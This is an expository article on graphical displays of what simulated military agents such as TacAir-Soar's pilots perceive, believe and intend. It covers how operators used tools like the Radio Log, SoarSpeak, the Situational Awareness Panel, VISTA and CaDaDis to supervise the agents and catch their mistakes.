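# Displays of what computer-generated forces know and intend, and their use in human control

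## Computer-generated forces, situation awareness and supervision

Computer-generated forces (CGFs) are simulated soldiers, vehicles, aircraft and units controlled by software instead of human players. Armed forces use them to fill the battlefields of training simulators and war games. The more capable CGFs maintain a model of their surroundings, pursue goals and choose among tactics, but an icon moving across a map shows almost none of this. Since the late 1990s, developers have therefore built mental-state displays, which are graphical views of what an agent perceives, believes, wants and plans at a given moment. "Mental state" here refers to data inside a program and does not imply consciousness. It is still unclear how much these displays help operators, the people who direct, watch or check the forces, to steer them and catch their mistakes.

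### What the forces are for, and who decides for them

The Technical Cooperation Program's *Human Performance Modeling in Military Simulation* (2004), a survey by defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, lists four uses of military simulation: developing and buying new systems, evaluating existing operational plans, working out new ways of fighting, and training tactics. Much of the demand for computer-generated forces arises because exercises need more simulated entities than the available people can play. Planners of a 1997 American exercise wanted about 50,000 entities but could provide only about 1,000 human participants, so software had to supply the rest.

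Computer-generated forces must meet a higher standard in analysis than in training. A trainee needs an opponent who fights more or less as a real one would. For an analyst comparing two war plans, that is not enough, because a result that depends on a simulated commander's blunder is no evidence about the plan. Canadian military staff at the Army Simulation Centre in Kingston told the survey team that operational units would not want unvalidated models of human behaviour in their analyses, because the models added uncertainty to a problem that was already hard to evaluate.

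Most CGFs of that period were semi-automated forces, which carry out simple orders themselves and leave tactical judgement to a human operator. They usually run on a finite state machine. A programmer lists the states a unit can be in (such as driving in column or returning fire), the commands it accepts in each state, the actions that follow each command, and the conditions that trigger an action. The Technical Cooperation Program points out that such a machine has no model of perception or information gathering, so a person has to plan the unit's tactics. In ModSAF, an American system then in use at training sites around the world, any departure from the listed states and conditions produced unrealistic behaviour. A semi-automated platoon could drive to a hill, but it had no knowledge of the likely avenues of attack, how to overlap its fire, or how to use the ground for cover. The operator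 had to supply this knowledge, often for many vehicles at once, and needed about six months of training.

An intelligent force makes its own tactical decisions from stored knowledge, goals and a picture of its situation. The best-known early example is TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot that flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour exercise in 1997, according to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999). *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, contrasts semi-automated forces, which rely on some higher level for judgement, with intelligent forces, which have judgement built into every entity and in which a human intervenes as a real commander would, by radio or data link. JSAF, a successor to ModSAF, combined the two approaches, running most of its units on task lists of the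 older kind and using the more elaborate agents only for its fixed-wing aircraft.

Giving judgement to the software makes command simpler but makes the forces' behaviour harder for the operator to understand. The operator of a semi-automated platoon knows why it moved because they ordered the move, but when an agent decides, the reason is in the program. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, who worked for the company that developed TacAir-Soar commercially, called the behaviour of such forces "inscrutable to non-developer users" in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006) and counted this among the causes of their high cost.

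### What a map leaves out

A simulation is usually displayed as a map seen from above, with an icon for each entity. When a fighter turns sharply left, its icon moves in much the same way whatever the reason for the turn. The fighter may be manoeuvring for position, since a pilot about to intercept likes to be several kilometres to one side of the opponent's line of flight. It may have just fired a radar-guided missile and be turning its nose away to slow its approach while its radar still guides the missile. It may be evading a missile, since some radars cannot detect an aircraft flying at right angles to the beam, and a well-timed turn can leave the missile without guidance. It may also be following a controller's order to change heading, or be a wingman copying its leader.

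The turn may also be an error, and in that case the map can mislead the operator. Developers who want humanlike behaviour restrict an agent to what a real pilot could sense. A simulated pilot who flies a full circle loses radar contact with everyone else and then has to work out which blip is which from the time elapsed and the speeds involved, and may get it wrong. The map still draws every aircraft where it truly is. An operator can see that the nearest blip is a friend without knowing that the agent has taken it for an enemy.

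A map also cannot show why something did not happen. Taylor and colleagues wanted their software to answer questions such as "Why didn't you fire your missile?", and an unfired missile leaves no track to inspect. Nielsen and colleagues encountered the same need in 1998. The military experts who evaluated the simulated pilots could already inspect the data entering the system, but they wanted to better understand what went into the decisions.

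### Situation awareness, the agent's and the operator's

Those experts were asking about what researchers who study pilots call situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed a definition in 1988 that has three levels. The first is perception of the relevant elements in the surroundings, such as a contact at a particular bearing, range and altitude. The second is comprehension of what they mean together, for example that the contact is hostile and is heading for the airfield under guard. The third is projection of what will happen next, for example that the contact will be in missile range within a minute or so. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) adopted this scheme for military simulation and noted that soldiers often use the term more narrowly, for the positions of friendly and enemy troops. It also distinguished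 situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process that produces it.

The levels of situation awareness help to sort what an agent has available to display. The National Research Council described the computer-controlled enemies in a trainer for small infantry units. Each enemy kept a list of other combatants, marked for instance as undetected or as detected but unrecognised, with a position and possibly a velocity. It drew no further conclusions, such as that four figures behind a wall were probably part of a squad. However well designed, a display of such an agent's mental state could show only first-level awareness.

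Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two researchers on cockpit automation, regarded "situation awareness" as just a label for a variety of mental activities. Defenders of the concept reply that it predicts performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis that found 47 studies in which it did. The meta-analysis is Endsley's own, and a count of favourable studies doesn't show how many others found no link. The three levels can serve as a checklist for judging displays even if this dispute isn't settled.

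Confusing the agent's awareness with the operator's is more damaging. The agent has a picture of the battlefield, while the operator has a picture of what the agent is doing, what it has noticed and what it will do next. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) distinguishes "agent SA", awareness of the artificial teammate, from awareness of the task and of the teamwork. Either picture can be accurate when the other is wrong. For example, an operator may see from a display that the agent has mistaken its wingman for an enemy, or may watch only the map and overrule an agent that has everything right. The National Academies committee expected many such mismatches, because people and software draw on different sensors and interpret what they receive through different models. Experimenters testing a display therefore have to specify whose awareness they measured, and of what. Improving the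 display can raise only the operator's awareness, unless the operator then corrects the agent.

### Supervisory control and what it costs

An operator of intelligent forces works by supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it, and stepping in when needed, rather than steering it by hand. This lets one person manage many entities, but it creates problems familiar from aviation and process control. People who supervise a system that nearly always works tend to check it less, which researchers call complacency. People who have not been making the decisions also lose track of the situation, so when something goes wrong they must rebuild their picture of it before they can act. This "out-of-the-loop" problem makes them slow to notice a failure and take over.

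The National Academies committee describes "on-the-loop" operation, in which the system works too fast, or on too much data, for a human to intervene before an error occurs. The human can still switch the automation off or change its behaviour for the next time. Errors by simulated forces are less serious, because they spoil an exercise but kill no one. The operator can also replay a behaviour trace, a time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, internal states and actions, after the exercise.

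One proposed remedy is a display that shows the agent's state. Agent transparency is the degree to which an interface lets a person understand an agent's intentions, reasoning and expected results, and some researchers divide it into three levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. A 2019 report from the US Army Research Laboratory treats visualisation as a way to convey this information, including uncertainties. Evidence on automation in general is encouraging. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies which found that transparent automation had significant benefits against out-of-the-loop effects.

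There is disagreement, however, about when such displays are useful. The committee held that decisions under time pressure will depend mostly on what a display shows live, and that explanations, which look backward, mainly improve the operator's understanding for later occasions. It also reported the opposing view that nobody has attention to spare for reviewing an agent's performance during a demanding military task, so operators should learn to understand the agent in training and briefing beforehand or in debriefing afterwards. On that view, a live display adds to workload, the mental effort a task demands, at the worst time, though the same display could be useful in an after-action review.

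### How a Soar agent holds its state

Such displays require the agent to have a state that can be shown. Many of the early intelligent forces had one because their developers built them in Soar, a general framework for building agents that dates from the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar's working memory as maintaining the agent's "situational awareness", which consists of perceptual input, intermediate conclusions, active goals and hypothetical states, nearly all represented as symbols. The agent's skills are stored separately in long-term memory, as if-then rules that respond to the contents of working memory.

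In Soar, behaviour comes from a repeating decision cycle. When a simulated pilot on patrol detects an aircraft on radar, for example, the input phase adds the contact's position, heading and speed to working memory. In the elaboration phase, all matching rules fire in parallel. Some add conclusions, such as that the contact is hostile. Some propose operators, which are actions or steps of reasoning, such as "intercept" or "continue patrol". Others record preferences among the proposed operators. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Rules tied to that operator then apply it by changing working memory or creating a command, and the output phase passes any command to the aircraft.

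A conclusion drawn during elaboration lasts only as long as the facts behind it hold. For example, "in range" disappears automatically when the contact moves out of range. A change that an operator makes, such as a note that the pilot has fired a missile, persists until something removes it. A display of working memory therefore includes both conclusions that update automatically and records that can become outdated.

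Soar creates a new goal when the agent reaches an impasse, which happens if no operator is available, the preferences do not settle the choice, or the selected operator cannot be carried out at once. Soar then opens a substate in which to resolve the impasse. "Intercept" is too large to execute directly, so it stays selected while the agent works on something more specific below it. The agent's current goals, from the overall mission down to the present step, form a goal stack. The pilot's stack might be: carry out the mission, intercept, use a missile, reach a launch position, gain distance to the side, turn. When the aircraft has gained the distance it needs, Soar removes that goal and everything below it.

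A Soar agent suits a display because its beliefs have names, its rejected proposals sit in memory beside the chosen one, and its stack comes close to showing why it made a particular turn. But Laird notes that Soar prescribes no structure for goals or for most other contents of working memory, so each developer has to specify what the display should pick out, and the meaning of a label like "threat" depends entirely on how the rules use it. *Integrative Architectures for Modeling the Individual Combatant*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1998 volume on military simulation, gives about 50 milliseconds for each elementary operator. An agent can therefore apply up to twenty operators a second, and a display must leave most of them out.

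The goal stack can also mislead even when it is accurate. Soar allowed only one active stack, so programmers of simulated pilots in the mid-1990s sometimes had to add an unrelated task at the bottom of it. If a simulated pilot was turning into position while trying to interpret an enemy's manoeuvre, the stack would show "interpret manoeuvre" as a subgoal of "turn". A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the pilot was interpreting the manoeuvre in order to turn.

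### Faithful displays and appropriate reliance

One standard for every display of this kind is faithfulness, which means showing the states that actually produced the agent's behaviour rather than a plausible story about it. In principle, one can test this by rerunning the simulation. If the screen gives a belief as the reason for a turn, removing the belief should remove the turn, unless another reason was sufficient by itself. Faithfulness is easier to achieve when the display reads directly from the agent's working memory than when a separate program infers the agent's reasons from outside. Taylor and colleagues chose the second design so that their explanations would work with many kinds of agent, and they acknowledged the drawback of being "a step removed from the internals". Reasons inferred this way may be right, but someone has to check them.

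Appropriate reliance means that the operator accepts the agent's choice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. These two abilities need separate scores, because an operator who approves everything from an agent that is right eight times in ten would score 80 per cent overall without catching a single error. Some experiments therefore report correct use and correct rejection separately.

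Trust ratings are a poor substitute for either figure. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations encouraged people to over-rely on automation, even when the explanations gave them no meaningful new information. People could rate an unfaithful display very highly on a trust questionnaire. A faithful display could also fail on reliance because it showed more than anyone could read in the time.

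A CGF is seldom meant to win by any available means, which further complicates judging whether its choices are right. A simulated pilot that wins by exploiting a quirk of the simulator has failed. If it flies as a real opponent would, it may have done what the exercise required even if it loses. The operator who judges its choices needs to know what it was trying to do and what the people running the exercise wanted from it.

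## TacAir-Soar: how operators followed and directed simulated pilots

TacAir-Soar is a program that plays individual pilots and air controllers in simulated battles. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing it in 1992 with support from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The company Soar Technology (SoarTech) later brought it into regular military training. SoarTech's current product for simulated teammates and opponents, *AITeamMATE*, builds on it.

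Each agent represents one person with one mission. A briefing before take-off specifies details such as whether it leads or follows and in what formation, and it then flies without a script. In a 1995 version, an agent read 50 values describing its own state and up to 13 more for each contact on radar or in sight, so a pilot tracking ten aircraft could have 180 values. It could issue 26 types of command to steer the aircraft, adjust the radar, fire missiles or work the radio. Anyone supervising the agent sees only a small selection of these values and commands.

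### The 1997 exercise

TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997 (STOW-97), a 48-hour exercise that Jones and colleagues call the system's "most dramatic use". STOW-97 was a DARPA programme to simulate a whole theatre of war down to the single vehicle, and it formed part of an exercise that the US Atlantic Command scheduled for late October and early November 1997. Feldmann and Muller wrote before the exercise, in *DARPA STOW Synthetic Forces*, that the simulated forces had to be good enough to train the staff of a joint task force. The battlefield was a simulated 500-by-700-kilometre area of South West Asia.

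The simulated pilots shared this battlefield with semi-automated forces and with rule-based command units that could plan and replan. Operators had some crude controls for the ground battle. A "Bomb Button" let them immediately drop artillery fire or a 500-pound bomb on any location, which was useful for disrupting a ground manoeuvre. The simulated pilots received their orders by radio or data link instead.

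A simulated pilot could attack an aircraft on its own side by mistake, so an operator had reason to care which aircraft it took for enemies. Ground vehicles could not make this mistake because, to save computing time, they ignored friendly vehicles when they looked for targets. There were few enough aircraft that the designers did not need this shortcut for them.

### Fewer orders, more to interpret

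Behaviour that nobody had ordered could be hard to interpret, as it was in RoadRunner '98, a five-day training exercise for fighter crews and airborne controllers in July 1998. TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties in the exercise, and its F-16s joined human pilots who were flying in simulators. Nielsen and colleagues report that during the first two days the simulated pilots shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did.

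The simulated F-16s were too busy chasing enemy fighters to attack the air defences and airfields they had been assigned, so this was less of a success than it looks on a scoreboard. When escorts failed to keep the fighters away, the F-16s had to fight their way to their targets. As the trainees improved over the week, the simulated pilots returned to their missions, and by the end they almost always reached their targets. An operator who saw one of them leave its route on the second day could not have told from the map whether it was defending itself, which would mean the escorts needed correcting, or had lost track of its task, which would mean the software did.

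During the same exercise, a human pilot lost contact with the flight leader, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance before a controller intervened. Nielsen and colleagues cite this as evidence that the simulated pilots were hard to distinguish from people. The evidence is weak because it comes from one confused pilot, who could judge only how the other aircraft looked and flew. Even if it flew realistically, the reasons for its manoeuvres could have been quite unlike a human's.

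As early as 1995, the developers could open small windows beside the map that listed each simulated pilot's active goals. They also linked the rules behind each behaviour to the military doctrine and expert interviews that supported it, so a reviewer could check where a rule came from. These aids suited people examining the software, while people taking part in an exercise relied mainly on the radio.

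This was a deliberate choice. Nielsen, Koss and colleagues argue in *Communication with Intelligent Agents* that a simulated force should provide "neither more nor less information than actual human communication". The rule makes sense for training, because a controller who can read a pilot's beliefs off a screen gets no practice in relying on the radio. It also limits what a supervisor can learn, because the simulated pilots, like real ones, did not broadcast their reasons for every turn.

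### The Communications Panel

TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots exchanged messages as lines of text in the standard English of military radio. They could not understand free-form language, so they relied on more than 200 templates, or set sentences with blanks. For example, the template for handing an aircraft over to another controller had blanks for the controller's name, the radio frequency and a location. A pilot that received a message compared its words with the templates' keywords. If it found a match, it copied the values from the message into the blanks and updated its own knowledge. It could not process a paraphrase or a partial message unless a programmer had anticipated it.

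The Communications Panel was a window with menus containing almost all the templates, so people didn't have to remember the wording. To make an aircraft wait somewhere, the operator chose a category of message and then the "hold-at-position" template. The text of the order appeared with menus and boxes for the missing details, such as the aircraft's call sign, a bearing and range from a fixed point, and an altitude. The operator then clicked "send" to pass the finished sentence to one or more agents, which broadcast it more widely if appropriate.

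Randolph Jones, who wrote the first version of TacAir-Soar, presented this work in the conference paper "A graphical user interface for human control of intelligent synthetic forces" (1998). Another paper by Jones, from about 1999, was on the graphic visualisation of situation awareness and mental state. The full texts of both papers are harder to find than citations of them, so the description of the panel here follows Nielsen, Koss and colleagues.

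The panel showed operators which orders the simulated pilot could understand, so they would not waste time on impossible ones. Operators had to look elsewhere to see what the pilot was doing and whether a new order would interrupt something important.

### The Radio Log and the problem of silence

Along with the panel, operators had the Radio Log, which they could attach to any single agent. It showed a separate text screen for each frequency the agent was tuned to, listing every message since the operator had opened the log. Colours distinguished sent messages from received ones and highlighted the latest message on each frequency. A tactical aircraft generally had three radios, so the operator had little to keep track of.

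The log accurately showed which orders and warnings had reached the simulated pilot and what it had replied. If a pilot flew into an area after another aircraft had warned of enemies there, the operator could check whether the warning had arrived. However, "received" meant only that the pilot was listening on that frequency, and the message could have been for someone else. The log did not show what the pilot had concluded from a message, or anything it had learned from radar or by sight.

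Military pilots say little, which limited the log further. Each transmission gives an enemy a chance to detect the sender and takes up a shared channel, so pilots agree on as much as possible beforehand and generally communicate by exception. A flight leader need not announce a turn, because the wingmen see it and follow. In combat, talking can overload a pilot, and an interceptor pilot may use the code word "Judy" to tell the controller to stop sending positions. TacAir-Soar's developers built these habits into their agents. The log therefore probably had the fewest messages during a fight, when the pilots were making their fastest decisions and an operator might most want an explanation.

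### Status reports

Status reports partly made up for this silence. Each aircraft sent its controllers a short, structured message when it entered a new phase of its mission, and repeated it at regular intervals, for example every five minutes while on station. The phases were proceeding to station, on station, attacking, refuelling and returning to base. Every report gave the mission's priority and the weapons available. Other details depended on the phase. For example, an aircraft reported its remaining time on station only while it was there.

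Of the four tools, this one came closest to showing what an agent was trying to do. The mission phase corresponds roughly to a goal near the top of the agent's goal stack, and the weapons and remaining time help a controller judge what the aircraft can still do. A controller with many aircraft could use these reports to decide which one to send against a new threat.

The reports gave no more detail than that. From "attacking" alone, a controller could not tell whether an F-16 was bombing its assigned airfield or fighting off an interceptor, the difference that mattered at RoadRunner. The reports also omitted goals lower in the stack, such as gaining distance to the side before firing, and the agent's judgement of who was hostile. A report could also be several minutes old if the phase had not changed.

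### SoarSpeak

SoarSpeak let people talk to the agents. Soar Technology built it around ViaVoice, IBM's commercial speech program, partly to show that an inexpensive product could do the work of a costly custom system. When a controller told an aircraft, such as Hornet 1, to fly a heading of 090, ViaVoice compared the sounds with a grammar of expected phrases. SoarSpeak turned a successful match into text, added the radio and frequency, and sent the result over a network to the simulation. There, an agent with special rules for relaying messages collected the text and transmitted it on its own simulated radio, and Hornet 1 handled it like any other message. The developers gave these rules only to selected agents, so that a pilot in a dogfight would not spend time relaying other people's orders.

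To hear replies, the user chose which agents to listen to, and a synthetic voice read out their transmissions. The user could give each agent a different pitch and tempo. The voices still sounded like a computer, which the developers considered a shortcoming because they wanted their pilots to pass for human. Some users, however, found it helpful in certain kinds of training to know which pilots were software.

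A controller using SoarSpeak heard the same sort of information that the Radio Log displayed as text. Spoken orders could also fail in new ways. If the speaker paused too long, ViaVoice sometimes treated the pause as the end of the command and rejected the fragment, and the speaker had to start again. A stray "um" could also cause trouble. Long orders were the most vulnerable, such as one that gives an aircraft returning to a ship its heading, holding position, altitude and approach time.

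An aircraft might fail to respond because ViaVoice had misrecognized the order, because the aircraft's radio was tuned to another frequency, or because the pilot had received the order but had a reason not to carry it out. The controller could use the Radio Log to narrow this down, since an order that appeared there had at least reached the aircraft.

SoarSpeak did well in its first public demonstration, at COYOTE '98, a showcase of new training technology at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Arizona. Human controllers at a base in New Mexico directed simulated fighters by voice through a continuous air battle. Once the controllers had learned the vocabulary, no operator had to step in. New pilots could lead a simulated wingman into combat after five minutes of instruction, according to one of the developers' accounts, or ten, according to the other. Neither account gives an error rate,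 and COYOTE was an event for showing products at their best.

### The wingman that would not turn

An incident with one of these wingmen at COYOTE best illustrates the operator's problem. The first human pilot to lead it, flying an F-16 simulator, used imprecise wording, and the wingman moved out of the leader's sight. The leader told it to turn to heading 270. The wingman answered "Roger", asked the leader to authenticate, and kept flying straight.

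The wingman was following procedure when it acknowledged its leader's order and then did not act on it, although this looked like a malfunction. "Roger" confirms only that a message has arrived, and the procedures required a pilot to verify unknown directives before obeying them, since an enemy may transmit false orders on a friendly frequency. In a typical check, the pilot sends two code words and the sender must reply with the correct third. When the leader authenticated correctly, the wingman turned at once and rejoined the formation.

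An operator with the Radio Log open would have seen the order come in and the wingman's challenge go out. Anyone who knew the procedure could have worked out that the wingman was waiting for a reply, but it would have been harder to discover why it had challenged the sender. Losing sight of the leader is a plausible cause, though neither published account confirms it. SoarSpeak may have made the problem worse because it passed on the words and the frequency but not the voice, which a human wingman might have recognised.

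The other tools would have helped less. The mission phase had presumably not changed, so a status report would have looked normal, and the Communications Panel could have shown only that "turn" was an order the wingman understood. An impatient operator who could force the turn would have got the aircraft back into formation, but would have overruled a decision that was correct by the rulebook. Worse, the operator might have reported a fault, and a programmer might have removed the check. Nielsen and colleagues joked that they had a "novice pilot" for a wingman, and a more experienced one might have been less formal.

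Another COYOTE demonstration produced a similar puzzle. The organisers simulated clouds and a severe dust storm over an airfield during an air strike, and the TacAir-Soar aircraft broke off both of their final attacks because visibility was too poor. On a map without weather, they would have appeared to reach the target and not bomb it, for no apparent reason.

In both cases a single line of text, such as "sender not verified" or "target not visible", would have cleared up the confusion. The agent needed that information to make its decision, so it was available to display. The developers tried to show such information in the Situational Awareness Panel, which they built at the military experts' request. Nobody seems to have tested how well operators understood the pilots with the radio tools alone, so the case for the panel rested on the experts' requests and on incidents like these.

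### Relaying orders aboard ship

In 1999 TacAir-Soar became part of a trainer for air controllers, intended for the amphibious assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard. To deal with the agents' limited language, the US Navy put a human instructor between the trainee and the simulated aircraft instead of SoarSpeak. Feldmann, Kollmorgen and Cavitt describe the arrangement in *BFTT AMN Application of STOW Technologies for Category 1 Naval Training*. The trainee sat at the ship's own console and gave orders by voice to a "pseudo-pilot" in another room, who replied as a real pilot would and entered the order on a graphical panel. The simulated aircraft then manoeuvred, the software fed its new position to the ship's radar, and the symbol moved on the trainee's screen.

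A person can understand an order that a speech program would reject, so trainees did not have to word everything exactly. This is a drawback in a training system meant to keep controllers proficient in the correct terminology, because a helpful instructor may act on a sloppy order that a real pilot would have questioned, and the trainee may never learn of the mistake.

The Navy required that no more than three pseudo-pilots be able to control 34 aircraft, with a goal of 41, or about 11 to 14 aircraft each. The designers hoped to make this manageable with single-click commands and agents that could fly standard departures and approaches by themselves. These figures were design requirements and do not measure how well three people could keep up.

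A pseudo-pilot responsible for a dozen aircraft would have to rely on noticing the one that was behaving oddly. This was harder in the trainer because some aircraft were supposed to behave oddly. The Navy wanted trainees to practise handling simulated emergencies in which an aircraft began its approach late, came in too fast or lost its navigation system. A late approach could therefore be part of the lesson, the result of a wrongly entered order, or a software fault.

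Some faults came from the flight model rather than the agents' decisions. When the developers first tested a new flight model for the trainer, aircraft did not always carry out their commands, and their speed and altitude sometimes oscillated. One manoeuvre that went wrong was climbing to a new altitude at constant speed. The team built a separate program to test the flight model in isolation and found errors including wrong unit conversions and faulty arithmetic. A display of the agent's goals could have helped rule out the agent's decisions as the cause. If it showed that the agent was trying to climb to 21,000 feet at constant speed while the aircraft wavered on the way up, the developers would know to check the simulated physics.

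Soar Technology later tried to have software do much of the pseudo-pilot's job. In *An Intelligent User Interface for Enhancing Computer Generated Forces*, Stensrud, Taylor and colleagues (2008) describe an assistant that translates a controller's spoken orders for several kinds of simulated force and reports back on their progress. In *Formative Evaluation of an IUI for Supervisory Control of CGFs*, Taylor and Stensrud (2011) still found that keeping computer-generated forces tasked took a great deal of effort, and that users had to work to stay aware of what the forces were doing.

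## The Situational Awareness Panel and the VISTA toolkit

The Situational Awareness Panel displayed a TacAir-Soar agent's own view of the fight. A radar-style picture marked the friendly and enemy aircraft the agent knew of, and the panel also showed the agent's goals, weapons, waypoints and routes. Taylor and colleagues describe it as a tool for understanding what an agent does and how it decides, "given the agent's knowledge of its situation".

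Military experts asked for a display of this kind in 1998, and Soar Technology had a version by spring 2001. At the Soar workshop that May, Randolph Jones gave a talk called "Graphical Visualization of Agent Thinking", and Frank Ritter of Pennsylvania State University gave an update on an evaluation of the panel. Glenn Taylor presented VISTA, the general toolkit behind the panel, at the 2002 workshop.

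### A picture that can be wrong

Testers usually watched these agents in the JSAF simulation, whose map already showed a simulated pilot's position, altitude, speed, heading and weapons. The panel added the pilot's goals and the range and bearing of each enemy. It showed what was in the agent's memory, while the map showed the simulation's true state, so the two could differ whenever the agent had missed something, misjudged it, or not yet noticed a change.

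The panel shows what the agent believes, which may differ from what is true in the simulation. An empty patch of sky means only that the agent knows of nothing there. A contact may be an old sighting whose position the agent has estimated from its last known speed, and the agent may be wrong to label an aircraft "hostile". Correcting the display with the simulation's own data would make it more accurate, but developers could then no longer use it to find the agent's mistakes. An operator who watched only the panel would come to share those mistakes, so it is most useful beside a map of the true situation.

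### How VISTA gets data to the screen

VISTA stands for Visualization Toolkit for Agents. Taylor, Jones and colleagues described it in a 2002 conference paper as a generic toolkit. Developers could use the same parts to build displays for quite different agents, and the Situational Awareness Panel applied the toolkit to air combat.

When a simulated pilot's radar picks up a new aircraft, the contact enters the agent's working memory. Code attached to the agent then sends a message about it to a VISTA application through a network socket, a channel between two running programs. The code reports changes as they happen, such as a new contact or an abandoned goal, so it doesn't have to keep sending everything the agent knows.

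When the message arrives, VISTA turns it into a data object of a suitable class. The toolkit has ready-made classes for goals, perceptions, other agents, events and time, which its developers chose after analysing what agent systems have in common. Each class comes with a sample method for drawing it. The panel's developers added classes for air combat, including friendly and enemy contacts, weapons and the radar picture. Once VISTA has created the object, the display component for its class draws it, and later messages update the drawing.

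VISTA can also log the agent's activity and replay it. Replay matters more here than it would for an ordinary program, because a JSAF battle seldom runs the same way twice. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to small differences in timing and the agents' preferences, among other things. If a pilot agent makes a strange decision, restarting the exercise may not reproduce it, but with a log, an operator can rewind to the decision and see what the agent believed when it made it.

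Keeping the display in a separate program also makes it less likely to slow the agent down. Earlier tools often ran in the same process as the agent, and some users complained that the graphics took processor time and slowed the agent. In a real-time air battle, a slower simulated pilot might turn late or miss a shot, so the display would change the agent's behavior.

But the separation also means that the display holds a second copy of the agent's state, which can be wrong. When Soar withdraws a conclusion such as "in range", the display has to receive a message, or it will keep showing a belief the agent no longer holds. Someone has to write the code that sends these messages and revise it when the agent's rules change. Even a display that reads from working memory depends on that code for its accuracy.

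VISTA's standard classes store little information. *CaDaDis* (Tor, Ritter and colleagues, 2004) reports that the built-in goal object records the goal's name as text, and that the milestone object, which represents something the agent has completed, records a name and a time. An operator can learn from a list of goal names that a pilot is intercepting someone, but not the conditions that led the pilot to adopt the goal or the alternatives it passed over. Soar Technology later added explanation functions to the panel to supply these.

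### An invented intercept

The following intercept and its numbers are invented to show what a panel of this kind adds to a map. A simulated fighter patrols in a wide circle that takes two minutes to fly. It has orders to attack any enemy that comes within 50 kilometres of its patrol point. An enemy fighter is approaching from the north, and a friendly bomber is coming home from the same direction. All three fly at 15 kilometres a minute. The table gives positions relative to the patrol point, which the fighter crosses at the start and again after two minutes.

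| Time | True positions | What the agent believes | Goal stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes, fighter heading north | Enemy 70 km north. Bomber 60 km north and 18 km east. | The same, from radar. | Carry out mission > patrol > fly circle |
| 1 minute, fighter heading south | Enemy 55 km north. Bomber 45 km north and 18 km east. | The same, estimated from the last known speeds and headings. | Carry out mission > patrol > fly circle |
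| 2 minutes, fighter heading north | Enemy 46 km north and 12 km west, low in a valley where radar cannot detect it. Bomber 42 km north and 3 km east. | Enemy 42 km north and 3 km east, on radar. Bomber's position unknown. | Carry out mission > intercept enemy > use missile > reach launch position |

Halfway round the circle, the fighter's nose points away from both aircraft, so its radar detects neither. The agent assumes that they are flying on as before. This is correct for the first minute, but then both turn towards the west. When the fighter comes round to face north again, the agent expects to find the enemy 40 kilometres ahead. The radar shows a single blip less than four kilometres from the expected position, and the agent concludes that this is the enemy, when it is actually the bomber.

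Someone watching the map would see nothing wrong. An enemy has just come within 50 kilometres, and the fighter has left its patrol to meet it, as ordered. The fighter is heading about 19 degrees to the right of the enemy, which could pass for the usual approach from one side. The agent has done the right thing, since an enemy is close enough to attack, but for a mistaken reason.

The panel shows a hostile aircraft where the map shows the friendly bomber. The goal stack confirms that the fighter is flying towards the bomber to reach a firing position, rather than to escort it home. If the fighter's missiles have a range of 25 kilometres, the operator has about a minute to call the fighter off.

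The panel alone would not have revealed the mistake. The agent's picture is internally consistent, so the panel would show an enemy at a plausible distance and goals that fitted. The operator has to compare the two displays and notice that one aircraft is labelled differently on each. An operator looking after a dozen aircraft could easily miss this, so it would help if the software highlighted such disagreements. It could do so because the true positions are always available in a simulation, unlike in a real battle.

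The cause of the mistake is also unclear from the final moment alone. The operator would have to rewind by a minute to see that the fighter had lost sight of both aircraft and was estimating their positions. Even then, the operator could not tell this if the display drew estimated contacts in the same way as radar contacts.

### CaDaDis and the shape of a run

A different kind of display plots the agent's decisions over time, so that the user can see a whole stretch of behaviour at once. Ritter's group at Penn State built one, CaDaDis (Categorical Data Display), on top of VISTA. The US Office of Naval Research funded it through a subcontract with Soar Technology.

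A CaDaDis chart shows time from left to right and has a row for each category of event, usually a Soar operator such as "intercept". Each time the agent applies an operator, a mark appears in that operator's row, and lines join the marks. The lines form a regular zigzag when the agent repeats the same sequence and stay flat when it does one thing for a long time.

It is easy to read too much into these charts. The rows start in an arbitrary order, normally the order in which the agent first used each operator, so the height of a spike doesn't represent a quantity. The user can drag the rows into a more sensible order, which changes the shape of the chart even though the behaviour is the same. A line between two marks is supposed to represent a dependency, but if the agent hasn't sent any information about dependencies, CaDaDis can draw a line from the previous action instead. Someone who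 takes every line for a cause will then think one action led to the next when the line shows only their order.

In *Categorical Data Displays Generated from Three Architectures Illustrate Their Behavior*, Tor, Haynes and colleagues tried the charts on the demonstration programs that come with Soar. One solves the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board until they are in order. The program used two operators, one to evaluate the board and one to move a tile. The chart of an ordinary run alternated between them, with an occasional gap. This was a harmless loop, because the program makes progress by examining the board and then moving.

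Half of all starting arrangements of the 8-puzzle have no solution, and the team gave the program one of these. This time they added a Soar rule and a short function that reported which tile the program was moving, and they gave each tile its own row in the chart. The chart then showed the program moving tiles in recurring patterns without making progress. Tor and colleagues thought this would have been less apparent in a text trace. The chart could not show that the puzzle was unsolvable, since a program with a poor search strategy might also repeat moves in this way, but it would help a developer see where to look.

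A chart's usefulness depended on the choice of categories. When the team charted the same puzzle by the direction of each move, with rows for north, south, east and west, the chart was not useful. Readers also had to interpret the labels. In the chart of tile moves, the row called "Tile 3" stood for the empty space, which a reader could work out only by noticing that the program never used it.

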